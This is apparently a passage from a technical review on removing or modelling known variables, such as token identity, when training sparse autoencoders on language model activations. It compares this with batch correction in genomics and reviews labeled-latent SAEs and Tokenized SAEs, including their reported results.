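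| Correction | All tumors on all platforms | One subtype per platform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract each platform's average | 0.30 | 1.93 |
| Subtract each platform's average over replicates only | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Control genes | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Replicate differences | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Replicate differences, refined with a sparse dictionary | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Subtracting the platform average, which corresponds to subtracting a token average, works well when platform and subtype are unrelated but removes almost all of the subtype signal when they coincide. The uncorrected data score perfectly in that case only because the platform clusters match the subtypes.

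The method in the last row is the closest to training an SAE and its known component together. It alternates between estimating the unwanted variation and fitting a sparse dictionary to what is left, so the estimate no longer has to absorb the signal. This made the largest difference where the overlap was strongest. The same refinement was less reliable with control genes. In the third dataset, on rats given one of eight drugs, it raised the error from 4.7 to 5.4 on a scale up to 7.

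The quality of the controls mattered too. In the first dataset, the task was to separate 84 brain samples by sex. One correction had an error of 0.67 out of 1 with 799 control probes, which measure genes active in most cells, and 0.99 with all genes as controls. In the other two datasets, the chosen control genes were hardly better than arbitrary genes. In the rat data, replicates reduced the error from 5.9 to between 2.8 and 3.8, but they couldn't correct for the time of measurement, because no animal had replicates at different times.

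### Interactions between known and hidden variables

In all the statistical models so far, a hidden factor has the same effect whatever the value of the known variable. This isn't always true in language models. Houghton and colleagues found that the difference between a word's noun and verb uses partly depends on the word.

Märtens, Campbell and Yau (2019), in *Decomposing feature-level variation with Covariate Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, add such an interaction. For a hidden variable z and a known variable x, they model each measurement as

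constant + f₁(z) + f₂(x) + f₃(z, x)

The three functions are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves and surfaces. Without further constraints, f₃ could reproduce the other two, because a function of both variables can depend on just one of them. Märtens and colleagues therefore require f₁ and f₂ to average to zero, and f₃ to average to zero over each variable while the other is held fixed. The interaction f₃ then contains only what f₁ and f₂ can't explain, as in the earlier example with two tokens and two positions.

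In simulations, the hidden variable that Märtens and colleagues recovered correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true one, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for a similar model that ignored the known variable. A linear model with interactions did equally well on linear data, but its correlation fell to 0.84 on the most irregular curves. They also applied the method to 500 genes in 770 breast tumors, with patient survival as the known variable. Some genes varied only with the hidden variable, which seemed to track the progress of the disease. Survival shifted others by a constant amount. For the gene LPL, the relation to survival depended on the hidden variable.

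These constraints divide up a function of z and x, but they do not resolve the overlap between z and x. The model relies on a prior to do that, in which z has the same distribution for every value of x. The approach would also scale very poorly to tokens. With 50,000 tokens and 64,000 latents, there are 3.2 billion token-latent pairs, most of which hardly ever occur. Subtracting one average per token leaves all interactions in the remainder, where latents can still represent the important ones.

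### Subtracting a prediction or deleting directions

The word "orthogonal" can cause confusion here. In LVREML, it means that the values of a hidden factor are uncorrelated with the known variables across observations. It does not mean that the factor's direction in activation space is at right angles to the directions that the known variables use. A researcher who wants the second kind of orthogonality has to delete directions, which is a much more drastic operation:

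subtraction: x − m(c)

deletion: (I − P)x

P is the projection onto the space spanned by the differences between the stored vectors. Subtraction removes a different vector from each token's activation and keeps all dimensions. Deletion applies the same matrix to every activation and removes everything in that space, including variation unrelated to the known variable.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Token A contributes (2, 0), token B contributes (−2, 0), and a context feature adds (1, 1) to half the occurrences of each. Subtracting the token averages leaves (0.5, 0.5) when the feature is present and (−0.5, −0.5) when it is absent, so the feature keeps its direction. Deletion removes the first coordinate, because the token averages differ along it, and the feature appears only as (0, 1). If a third token contributes (0, 3), the token averages differ along both coordinates. Subtraction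 still works, but deletion removes both coordinates.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. Its activation space is spanned by as few as 769 token averages, unless they lie in a smaller space, so deleting every direction they span would leave nothing. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed similarly warn that, in gene data, regressing on the estimated unwanted factors removes the entire dataset once those factors have the same rank as the data. Deletion is only an option for known variables with few dimensions, such as position in GPT-2, where the position means have an estimated rank of about 11.

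A researcher could delete only the strongest few token directions, but the result depends heavily on how many are deleted. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed found this when they removed whole components from the brain tumor data with all tumors on all platforms. The error was 2 after removing two components, 0.15 after three and 1.83 after four. The first three contained the differences between platforms, and the fourth contained the subtypes.

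They therefore prefer ridge regression, a softer correction that removes less along directions where the control genes vary less. Applied to token averages, ridge regression multiplies the average of a token with n occurrences by n/(n + ν), where ν is a constant and the averages are measured from the common mean. With ν = 10, a token seen ten times loses half of its estimated average and one seen 10,000 times loses 99.9%. This protects against noisy averages for rare tokens. It doesn't address the overlap between cooking text and "oven", which is just as large when the average is precise.

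Subtraction may not remove all information about the token. It makes the average remainder the same for every token, so a linear regression on the remainder can't predict the token. A nonlinear classifier still might, for example because the remainders of different tokens spread out in different directions.

### What carries over to SAEs

The regression result applies to any dictionary, because a token average contains B + AL whether the researcher later uses PCA or an SAE. The theory of how to recover the factors carries over much less well to SAEs, because LVREML finds a small number of principal components, while an SAE learns more directions than the activations have dimensions.

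Other results don't fit SAEs either. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) gives conditions under which zeros in L determine the factors up to their sign, but leaves correlated factors to future work. For correlated factors, *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) requires the researcher to know, for each of the K factors, at least K − 1 measurements that the factor doesn't affect. An SAE with 64,000 latents would need 63,999 such measurements per latent, but an activation in Qwen3-8B has only 4,096 coordinates.

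Subtraction also causes a problem because the SAE's codes must be non-negative. If a feature is present in 80% of the occurrences of "oven" and 10% of those of "water", subtracting each token's average shifts the feature's code by −0.8 on "oven" and −0.1 on "water". The SAE's bias can absorb a shift that all activations share, but not one that differs between tokens. Subtraction can therefore make a feature depend on the token even if it didn't before.

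Noise is a much smaller concern here than in genomics. *Heterogeneity Adjustment with Applications to Graphical Model Inference* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the error that remains after subtracting factors from pooled data such as brain scans. One part comes from estimating the factors. The other part is present even if the factors are known exactly, because a regression on them also fits some of the remainder by chance. For token averages, this second part is the small-group error described earlier. It shrinks to 0.01% of the remainder's variance for a token seen 10,000 times, and SAE training sets are large enough to make it negligible for all but rare tokens.

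Subtraction therefore helps an SAE mainly by freeing the latents and active slots that tokens would otherwise occupy, whereas with 84 tissue samples the main benefit would be a more precise estimate. The main danger is bias. Fan and colleagues assume that the remainder is independent of the factors they subtract, which rules out the overlap. Where the overlap exists, more data doesn't reduce it. Averaging over a billion occurrences of "oven" from the same kind of text would give a more precise average, but that average would still include 0.8v.

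Language model researchers can create replicates far more easily than geneticists can. They can keep a passage fixed and change its last token, or put "oven" at the end of passages on many unrelated topics. If they pair tokens and passages at random, the topic of the passage no longer depends on the token, so the average for "oven" no longer includes an extra share of v from recipes. But many of these passages would make little sense, and the model may process "oven" differently at the end of a legal contract than in ordinary text. The average could then poorly predict the activations the SAE will train on.

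## Keeping known factors inside the model

If a researcher subtracts averages before training the SAE, the training can't correct errors in the known component. The researcher can instead reserve some factors for known structure, leave others free, and fit them all together. The joint fit can then revise a label that is partly wrong or drop one that explains nothing.

### Annotated factors in single-cell data

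Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell, and public databases list which genes take part in processes such as cell division. Buettner, Pratanwanich and colleagues (2017), in *f-scLVM*, combined the two in a factor model that also goes by the name slalom:

gene activity = known cell variables + annotated factors + unannotated factors + noise

The known cell variables, such as the laboratory batch, work like X in the regression model Y = XB + ZL + E. For an annotated factor, the researcher has a list of genes that a process should affect, but doesn't know how active the process is in each cell. The annotation therefore describes the factor's direction, a row of L, and fitting the model estimates the factor's values.

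Each pair of factor and gene has a weight and an on-off switch. The weight is exactly zero if the switch is off and comes from a normal distribution around zero if it is on. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The model treats the annotation as imperfect evidence about the switch. It assumes that the database lists 99% of the genes that belong to a process and 0.1% of those that don't. With even prior odds, a listed gene has a 99.9% probability of belonging to the process, and an unlisted gene has a 1% probability.

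The data can overturn either presumption. For a single cell, the data would have to favor removing a listed gene by about 990 to 1, or adding an unlisted one by about 100 to 1. Buettner and colleagues count the annotation once per cell, so adding more cells isn't enough by itself to override the database. After fitting, they add or remove every gene whose probability has crossed 50%.

Each factor also has its own variance for the nonzero weights. If a factor explains little, the fit shrinks this variance, which pulls all the factor's weights toward zero and effectively removes the factor. A researcher can therefore include dozens of gene sets without knowing which ones matter.

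The unannotated factors are either dense or sparse. Any given gene has a 99% prior probability of a nonzero weight in a dense factor and a 1% probability in a sparse one. Buettner and colleagues expect technical problems to affect most genes and biological processes to affect few, so they treat dense factors as probable artifacts and sparse ones as possible discoveries. By default, the software fits only dense factors alongside the annotated ones. It adds sparse factors if the number of changes to some gene set is at least the number of genes in the set. That many changes suggests that the annotated factor now represents a different process from the one it is named for, one for which the database has no gene set.

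### What the tests found

The first test used 182 mouse stem cells whose stage in the cell cycle was known from the experiment. Given 44 gene sets, the model selected five factors, two of which were enough to sort the cells by stage. It also added two established cell-cycle regulators to the gene set for a checkpoint before cell division. An older method, PAGODA, fits the gene sets separately. Its factors partly duplicated one another and separated the stages less well.

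Buettner and colleagues then simulated data in 44 settings, with 50 datasets for each. Their model outperformed other methods most when there were several unannotated factors and when the gene sets overlapped heavily. It repaired the gene sets very well when 1% to 10% of the annotations were wrong, and less well as errors became more common. The simulated data followed the additive model that the method assumes, so real data may be harder.

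In a dataset of 3,005 brain cells, the model added an average of 10% more genes to the 20 most relevant gene sets and removed 3% of the original ones. No complete list of correct answers exists for checking these changes, but the 13 genes it added to a muscle contraction set included several known markers of smooth muscle in blood vessels.

The last dataset, with 49,300 cells from the retina, shows that joint fitting and subtraction can be combined. One dense factor accounted for much of the variation and correlated with the number of genes detected per cell, a known technical artifact. Buettner and colleagues subtracted this factor after the joint fit and found two groups of astrocytes, a type of support cell, that had previously looked like one. The groups differed in the activity of 1,024 genes. That count alone is weak evidence of a biological difference, because the cells were grouped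 by gene activity in the first place, but many of the genes were related to inflammation, which makes such a difference plausible.

Joint fitting does not solve the problem of overlap. Buettner and colleagues warn that if cells of one type are mostly in one stage of the cell cycle, the model may merge the cell type and the stage into a single factor. Letting the model revise annotations could make the merger harder to notice, since the merged factor keeps its original name.

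This prior can't carry over directly to activations, because a researcher has no list of the coordinates that a feature should affect. The researcher can instead use labels for the observations, and may know, for example, which sentences are about cooking. An SAE version would put the prior on when a latent fires, with error rates that allow for wrong labels.

### Known variables that inform the factors

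*Supervised singular value decomposition and its asymptotic properties* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method, supervised singular value decomposition, that lacks the separate term *f-scLVM* has for known cell variables. The method keeps the earlier equation Z = XA + W but shortens the model to Y = ZL + E, so known variables can affect the measurements only through the factors. This assigns the overlap between known and hidden structure to the factors by assumption, because B is zero and everything that a regression on X finds belongs to them. The method becomes principal component analysis if the known variables are irrelevant, and a regression whose predictions lie in a few directions if they determine the factors completely.

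Lock and Li (2016), in *Supervised multiway factorization*, extend the method to data with more than two dimensions, such as color images, and give a formula for the estimated factor values. With one factor whose direction has length 1, it reduces to

estimate = (s × value in the data + σ² × value predicted from X) / (s + σ²)

Here s is the variance of W and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the estimate from the data alone is 3 and the prediction from the known variables is 1. If σ² equals s, the combined estimate is 2. If σ² is a ninth of s, the combined estimate is 2.8.

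In simulations with 100 samples, Lock and Li compared their supervised method with an unsupervised version. When the known variables fully determined the factors, supervision cut the error in the recovered signal from 54 to 25. When the variables were irrelevant, supervision did no harm. It still cut the error from 59 to 46, which Lock and Li attribute to shrinkage of noisy estimates, but the estimated directions were no more accurate.

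An SAE would probably gain less, because a language model's activations contain no measurement noise. As noise becomes small compared with s, the known variables stop influencing the factors, as Lock and Li also show. Labels need their own term in the training loss to shape an SAE's latents.

### Dictionaries built from labels

A researcher can also skip training and compute a dictionary directly from labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task in which GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They described each prompt by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Their vector for "recipient = Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that recipient, minus the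 average over all prompts. They then approximate an activation as

overall average + recipient vector + repeated-name vector + order vector

These vectors are the same group averages that a researcher would subtract, but here they are named entries in a dictionary. As with token and position, adding them up is accurate only if the attributes are nearly unrelated, which a researcher can arrange when generating the prompts. Unlike an SAE latent, each vector has the same strength every time it appears.

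Makelov and colleagues tested these dictionaries on the attention heads that earlier work had found responsible for the task. To see whether the reconstructions were sufficient, they replaced the real activations with them and measured how strongly GPT-2 still preferred the correct name. To see whether the reconstructions were necessary, they kept only the overall average activation and the reconstruction error. If the error contained nothing useful, GPT-2 should then do as badly as with the average alone. The dictionaries did well on both tests.

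Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for the task in SAEs trained without the labels, whether on the task's prompts or on web text. Some of the SAEs trained on the prompts were about as effective as the labeled dictionary at changing an attribute inside the model. So an unsupervised SAE can recover known attributes, at least when its training data consist of little else.

Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes "a crucial modeling decision". Including an extra attribute is fairly harmless. They prove that if an attribute is not linearly detectable in the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Omitting an attribute is worse, because this dictionary has no free entries, so whatever the labels miss ends up in the error.

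### SAEs with labeled latents

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained SAEs in which every latent has a label from the start. Their sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. This gives 159 latents: one for each occupation as subject, one for each as object, and one for each verb. The training loss is

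reconstruction error + α × cross-entropy between latents and labels

The second term converts the encoder's outputs (before negative values become zero) into probabilities and compares them with a target that gives one third each to the correct subject, verb and object. This pushes all other latents down, so training needed no separate sparsity penalty.

They compared these SAEs with unsupervised TopK SAEs on three text-embedding models and three language models. Their quality score is the probability that a latent is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on one without it, so 50% is chance. The table also includes the explained variance of a model that uses only the labels and in effect adds one fixed vector for each word in its role.

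| | Labels only, explained variance | TopK, explained variance | Labeled latents, explained variance | TopK, quality | Labeled latents, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 73% | 100% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 81% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 94% | 100% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.64 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 94% | 100% |
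| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 98% | 99% |

Using labels worsens reconstruction little or not at all here, but the SAEs being compared differ in both total and active latents. The TopK SAEs had 1,024 to 4,096 latents with 8 to 128 active, while the labeled SAEs had 159 latents and no limit on how many could be active. The comparison of quality scores also favors the labeled SAEs, because the TopK average includes many latents that need not correspond to any of the 159 concepts.

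The labels-only column suggests that the labeled latents carry more information than their labels. In Qwen3-8B, fixed vectors for the three words explain 71% of the variance, but the labeled SAE explains 99.8%. The three words determine the whole sentence, so most of the difference probably comes from interactions between them. The SAE can represent these interactions only by varying how strongly its latents fire. The strength of the "subject: actor" latent may therefore depend partly on the verb, and a researcher who reads it as a plain marker for actors would miss this.

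With only 159 latents and a label for each, Zhang and McCoy's SAEs can't discover anything new. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve a few latents and leave the rest free, which is closer to the design of *f-scLVM*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on facts about 1,000 invented people, such as their employers and birth cities. The SAE has one reserved latent for each of six kinds of fact and 10,000 free latents, and reads the activation at the end of a question. It first trains without labels. A second stage then adds three terms to the loss:

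- a cross-entropy term that makes the correct reserved latent the most active of the six
- a penalty on correlation between reserved and free latents
- a term that makes the reserved latent's value predict the first token of the answer

At layer 6, the correct reserved latent was the most active one for 91% of questions whose wording differed from the training questions. Yang and colleagues also added the direction of a different reserved latent to the activation, for example "university" when the question was about a birth date. In 85% of cases, GPT-2 then gave the fact that the added latent stood for, which in this example is the person's university.

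Because of the third term, a reserved latent has to help predict the answer as well as indicate what kind of fact the question asks for. The "birth city" latent therefore has to take different values for different cities, so its value no longer shows only the kind of fact. Yang and colleagues also note that the one-to-one match between latents and kinds of fact comes from the training, and that GPT-2 itself does not necessarily organize the facts this way.

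Other recent methods use labels differently. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) ties latents to labels for toxicity, writing style and private attributes. It reports that this improves detection of these concepts and allows steering with less damage to the text. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains only a decoder and fixes the sparse structure of concepts in advance, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

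### Are SAEs for discovering unknown concepts?

Reserving latents for known concepts may look like a poor use of an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most valuable for finding concepts that a researcher could not have specified in advance. They point out that the best-known negative results for SAEs come from tasks where someone supplies the concept. In one study of 113 text classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on activations. This is not surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model toward a given concept better than SAEs did.

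The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find a concept, such as which properties of a headline predict how many readers it attracts. An unreliable latent does less damage here because the researcher only needs it to form a hypothesis, which they can test by labeling the headlines directly.

Removing everything known before training would leave the whole sparsity budget for the unknown, but it would also remove possible answers to the researcher's question. Peng and colleagues do not recommend it, and their definition of "unknown" counts against it. A concept can be familiar and still be unknown in their sense, if the researcher does not know that it answers the question. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

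Removing known factors first could discard much of the information that matters in the name task. A researcher can record all three of the task's attributes before any training. Subtracting their vectors leaves the reconstruction error, and the necessity test showed that GPT-2 could do little of the task with only that error and the overall average. An SAE trained on that error would have had few latents relevant to how GPT-2 predicts the name, which is what the researcher wanted to understand.

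The argument does support removing a variable that can't be the answer to the research question. If a researcher already knows that headline length affects clicks and wants to know what else does, removing length loses nothing of interest, if length is unrelated to the other candidates. The researcher could instead train the SAE first and then select latents that predict clicks better than length alone does. The main advantage of removing length beforehand is that it frees part of the SAE's budget. Reserving a latent for length is a compromise that keeps the concept in the dictionary, labeled so that the researcher can skip it.

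### The costs of fitting everything together

The most obvious drawback is the need for labels, but some are much harder to get than others. Token and position are already known for every activation, including those from new text. If a reserved latent always has the value 1 when its token occurs, it is just a stored vector, and the SAE doesn't have to learn when to activate it. Concepts such as "asks for a birth city" need labels for training and an encoder that can recognize them afterwards. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the right attributes can take substantial work for each new task.

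The existing losses also make strong assumptions about the labels. Zhang and McCoy's target requires exactly three concepts per sentence, and Yang and colleagues' target requires exactly one per question, but ordinary text has no fixed number of concepts. Neither loss accounts for labeling errors, as *f-scLVM* does with its error rates, so a wrong label pulls the latent toward the wrong examples.

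Joint training also requires choosing more settings. Yang and colleagues weight five loss terms and train in two stages. When they skipped the unsupervised stage, reconstruction error rose by 61% and the free latents became highly redundant, although the reserved latents still identified the kind of fact about as well. In preliminary runs, a sparsity weight more than ten times the one they chose left too many latents permanently inactive. They did not search extensively for the best weights, so the method may be less sensitive to these settings than it appears. However, they evaluated it mainly on templated questions with 6 or 20 labels.

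The most serious problem is that free latents can duplicate the reserved ones. When Yang and colleagues removed the correlation penalty, the reserved latents still identified the correct kind of fact for 69% of newly worded questions, but the success rate for switching the answer fell from 85% to 5%. The free latents apparently now carried much of the information that GPT-2 uses. A reserved latent can therefore fire on the right inputs even though its direction has little influence on the model.

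The penalty that prevents this is a softer version of LVREML's rule that hidden factors must be uncorrelated with known variables, and it has the same weakness. A person's employer and city of work are correlated, so if one had a reserved latent, the penalty would discourage a free latent for the other, even if the model represents both.

The penalty may also work poorly for rare features. Yang and colleagues compute it on batches of 64 examples. A latent that fires on one activation in a thousand would not fire in 94% of such batches, and the penalty would have no effect on it there. Many latents in a large SAE trained on ordinary text are at least that rare, so preventing duplication would require much larger batches or a running estimate of the correlations.

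## Removing token identity

The current token is the easiest known variable to condition on because it comes with every activation and needs no labeling. The most developed version of this idea is the Tokenized SAE, which Dooms and Wilhelm presented at a machine learning workshop in 2024. They add a lookup table to the SAE and train the two together, instead of subtracting token averages in advance.

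### A table added at the decoder

For an activation x with current token c, a Tokenized SAE computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = b + w(c) + Dz

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. The only new term is w(c), the vector stored for token c, so the known component m(c) is now b + w(c).

A researcher who only wants to know which latents are active on a text can therefore ignore the table, but training and reconstruction require it. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that SAE training code usually shuffles activations from many texts and discards the tokens they came from, so researchers have to change the code to keep each activation with its token.

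Because the code z does not depend on w(c), we can work out what the table should contain for any given encoder and decoder. The squared error for a token is smallest when

w(c) = average of (x − b − Dz) over all occurrences of c

Each entry thus stores the average of what the latents don't reconstruct. If a latent already covers part of what occurrences of "oven" have in common, the entry for "oven" doesn't need to include that part. A table of averages subtracted beforehand can't adjust to what the latents cover.

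Training has to start somewhere, and Dooms and Wilhelm start the table from isolated-token vectors, written u(c) below. They also set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, which makes the untrained SAE return roughly the activation it receives. Since u(c) is itself a rough copy of the activation, adding the two at full strength would overshoot. A balance parameter α divides the work between them:

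w(c) = α u(c)

E = (1 − α) Dᵀ

All values of α gave better results than an ordinary SAE, and 0.5 worked well in every experiment. To measure how much of the isolated-token vector the table contains after training, Dooms and Wilhelm averaged w(c)·u(c) / ‖u(c)‖² over all tokens. The average was about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and 0.5 in its later ones. In Pythia 1.4B it was 0.45 in the middle layers and 0.4 in the later ones.

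These numbers depend on the starting value, so they are not a reliable measure of how much of the token's vector survives in context. In their longer account, Dooms and Wilhelm describe one run that drifted towards 0.3 and another, with a different α, that rose towards 0.5 and reached a lower loss. The common mean also distorts the numbers, because isolated-token vectors include it. If the token-specific part is 0.8 times as long as the shared part, as in GPT-2's early and middle layers, a table that kept only the shared part would still score about 0.61.

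The table also needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE (0.01 instead of 0.0001) because an entry changes only when its token occurs. With 12,288 latents and k = 30, the average latent is active on 0.24% of tokens, but the average entry in GPT-2's table of 50,257 applies to only 0.002%, about 120 times fewer. Dooms and Wilhelm first argued for a rate k times higher, then found that even higher rates worked better. They suggest adapting the rate to each token's frequency but did not try it.

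### Why the beginning-of-sequence marker matters

Making isolated-token vectors without the beginning-of-sequence marker would put each token in the first position, where activations are unusual whatever the token is.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by putting each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. In every model, more than 98% of the items developed extreme values in a few coordinates, which they rarely did at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, which a feed-forward step in an early layer then amplifies enormously. The extreme values persist until the last few layers cancel them. While they persist, the activations of different first tokens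 point in almost the same direction.

A table built without the marker would therefore contain tens of thousands of nearly identical vectors at most layers of these models. Putting the marker first moves the token to the second position, where its activation is much closer to normal. Dooms and Wilhelm also keep the marker because it attracts attention, and note that models behave strangely without it.

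Punctuation needs a separate check. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can develop the same extreme values even when they aren't the first token, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. A full stop's isolated-token vector could therefore be far longer than other tokens' vectors, and a poor estimate of the activations at most full stops in ordinary text.

### Isolated vectors or averages over contexts

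The obvious alternative to the isolated-token vector is the token's average activation over all its contexts. The two remove different things.

The average contains the part of the token's own vector that remains in context, plus the average contribution of accompanying features, such as 0.8 of the cooking vector v in the earlier "oven" example. The isolated-token vector contains no contribution from surrounding recipes. It may include some of v if the word alone leads the model to represent cooking, but that amount doesn't depend on the text used to train the SAE.

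The isolated-token vector also contains more than the token's identity. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) measured how far each layer's activations must be rotated to match either the input embeddings or the final activations, from which the model predicts the next token. In GPT-2 large and a small Pythia model, the first layer already rotates the activations strongly towards the final ones. The isolated vector for "United" therefore probably contains part of a prediction that "States" comes next. Subtracting the vector would remove this prediction along with the token's identity, which is a problem for researchers studying how the model completes common phrases.

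Computing all of GPT-2's isolated-token vectors takes only 50,257 two-token texts. The vector for a rare token is also as precise as the vector for a common one, whereas an average over a few occurrences is noisy.

Dooms and Wilhelm mention the average as an alternative but did not test it rigorously. They expected isolated vectors to contain less noise and bias. Older research on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, suggests otherwise. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, found that pooling over many contexts gave significantly better word vectors. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) calls the performance of isolated words on the standard tests dismal.

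The gap is sometimes smaller. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared vectors for isolated words with vectors averaged over 10 and 100 contexts in six languages. The averages did better throughout, but sometimes only slightly. On finding Finnish translations for English words, isolated vectors scored 0.486 and averages over 10 contexts scored 0.503. Using 100 contexts instead of 10 brought only marginal gains.

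These tests measure how well a vector represents a word's meaning, not how well it predicts the word's activations. With enough data, the average predicts activations with the smallest squared error of any fixed vector, so the isolated vector can at best equal it. The argument for using the isolated vector is that it leaves more of the accompanying features for the SAE to find.

### How much of the vector to subtract

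Subtracting isolated-token vectors without training a table can easily remove too much. Suppose u(c) has length 1 and context leaves 0.4 of it in place. The token then contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared size of the activation. Subtracting all of u(c) leaves −0.6, which contributes 0.36. The subtraction has more than doubled the squared size of the component it was supposed to remove, and the SAE now needs latents to correct for this.

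In general, if a share γ of the vector survives, subtracting the full vector changes the squared size from γ² to (1 − γ)². This is an improvement only if γ is more than 1/2. High cosine similarity between activations and isolated-token vectors doesn't guarantee that γ is this large, because cosine similarity ignores length.

A fitted coefficient avoids the problem. The researcher subtracts β u(c) and chooses β by least squares:

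β = Σ x·u(c) / Σ ‖u(c)‖²

The sums run over a sample of activations, with x and u(c) each measured from its own mean so that the common mean doesn't determine the result. In the example, β is 0.4, and subtracting 0.4 of the vector removes the token's contribution completely. If half of the occurrences keep 0.6 of the vector and the other half keep 0.2, β is still 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 of the vector then reduces the average squared size of the contribution from 0.20 to 0.04, whereas subtracting the whole vector would raise it to 0.40.

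One coefficient per layer is enough to prevent gross over-subtraction, and it works for rare tokens because all tokens share it. But it can only rescale the isolated vectors, so an average or a trained table will fit better if context also changes their direction. Dooms and Wilhelm report a median cosine similarity of 0.91 between trained entries and the isolated vectors they were initialized from. At that similarity, about 17% of an entry's squared length is orthogonal to the isolated vector, and rescaling can't reproduce that part.

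### Subtracting before the encoder

In a Tokenized SAE, the encoder receives the full activation, but the latents only have to reconstruct what the table leaves over. A commenter on Dooms and Wilhelm's longer account called this a weird job for an SAE and proposed subtracting the table entry from the encoder's input as well:

z = σ(E(x − b − w(c)) + a)

The output stays the same. If the table is fixed, this is equivalent to subtracting w(c) from every activation and training an ordinary SAE on the remainder.

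The encoder's bias can absorb a constant offset. But if a different vector is subtracted for each token, the bias would have to be a − Eb − Ew(c), which takes a different value for every pair of latent and token. For a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents, that makes 618 million values, which an encoder with one bias per latent can't reproduce.

Suppose a latent's encoder row gives 1 when its feature is present, but also responds weakly to the direction of "oven", which adds 1.5 on every occurrence. The latent then fires more strongly on "oven" without the feature than on other words with it, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Subtracting the entry for "oven" first would remove the 1.5. Training can instead turn the encoder row away from the directions of the most common tokens, but it can't avoid all 50,000 token directions in 768 dimensions.

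The argument for leaving the encoder alone is that the token can be useful evidence. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that the encoder might predict the latents better from the full activation. When they had earlier trained SAEs with the token directions removed from the encoder, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge tended not to fire on the words of the bridge's name. Leaving the encoder alone is also more practical, because subtracting first means that nobody can compute the latents without knowing the token. Dooms agreed that the commenter's version was worth trying.

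### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dooms and Wilhelm ran their most detailed comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters). They trained several types of SAE with and without a table, using 12,288 latents and about 300 million tokens for each. The SAEs with a table matched the reconstruction of the ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, for example 30 instead of 40. Their advantage was clearest when very few latents were active. This is partly because the table adds a vector on every token that isn't counted as an active latent, and one extra vector makes more difference alongside five latents than fifty.

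They then trained TopK SAEs with k = 30 on layers 5 to 11. The table improved reconstruction at every layer, and the improvement did not visibly shrink in deeper layers. The tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster, although each training step took 3% to 5% longer.

This speedup is real but easy to overrate, because an SAE's loss falls very slowly late in training and even a moderate improvement saves a lot of training time. For example, if the error fell as the −0.1 power of training time, an SAE with a 20% lower error would reach any given level about nine times sooner. The tokenized SAEs also start with a useful vector for every token, while ordinary SAEs have to learn theirs.

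Dooms and Wilhelm also used a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, with about 16,000 latents and k = 50. The table below gives added cross-entropy as a fraction of the model's original loss.

| Layer | Ordinary TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The relative benefit halves between layers 12 and 20, although the absolute gain stays at around 0.03. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and such a short run favors the version with a head start. Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up during training, but a run of 300 million tokens would be more convincing.

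The table also changed what the latents respond to. Fewer than 5% of the tokenized latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 responded strongly to any isolated token. To measure how much context each latent needed, Dooms and Wilhelm took the text that activated it most strongly and fed the model only the last few tokens, adding earlier ones until the latent reached 90% of its maximum. Tokenized latents were more likely than those trained without the table to need at least three tokens.

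To judge quality directly, they scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE a latent came from. Complexity runs from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for a pattern without exceptions. "ReLU" is the early type of SAE that replaces negative values with zero, and the public SAE is the one in which Dooms and Wilhelm had counted token latents.

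| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
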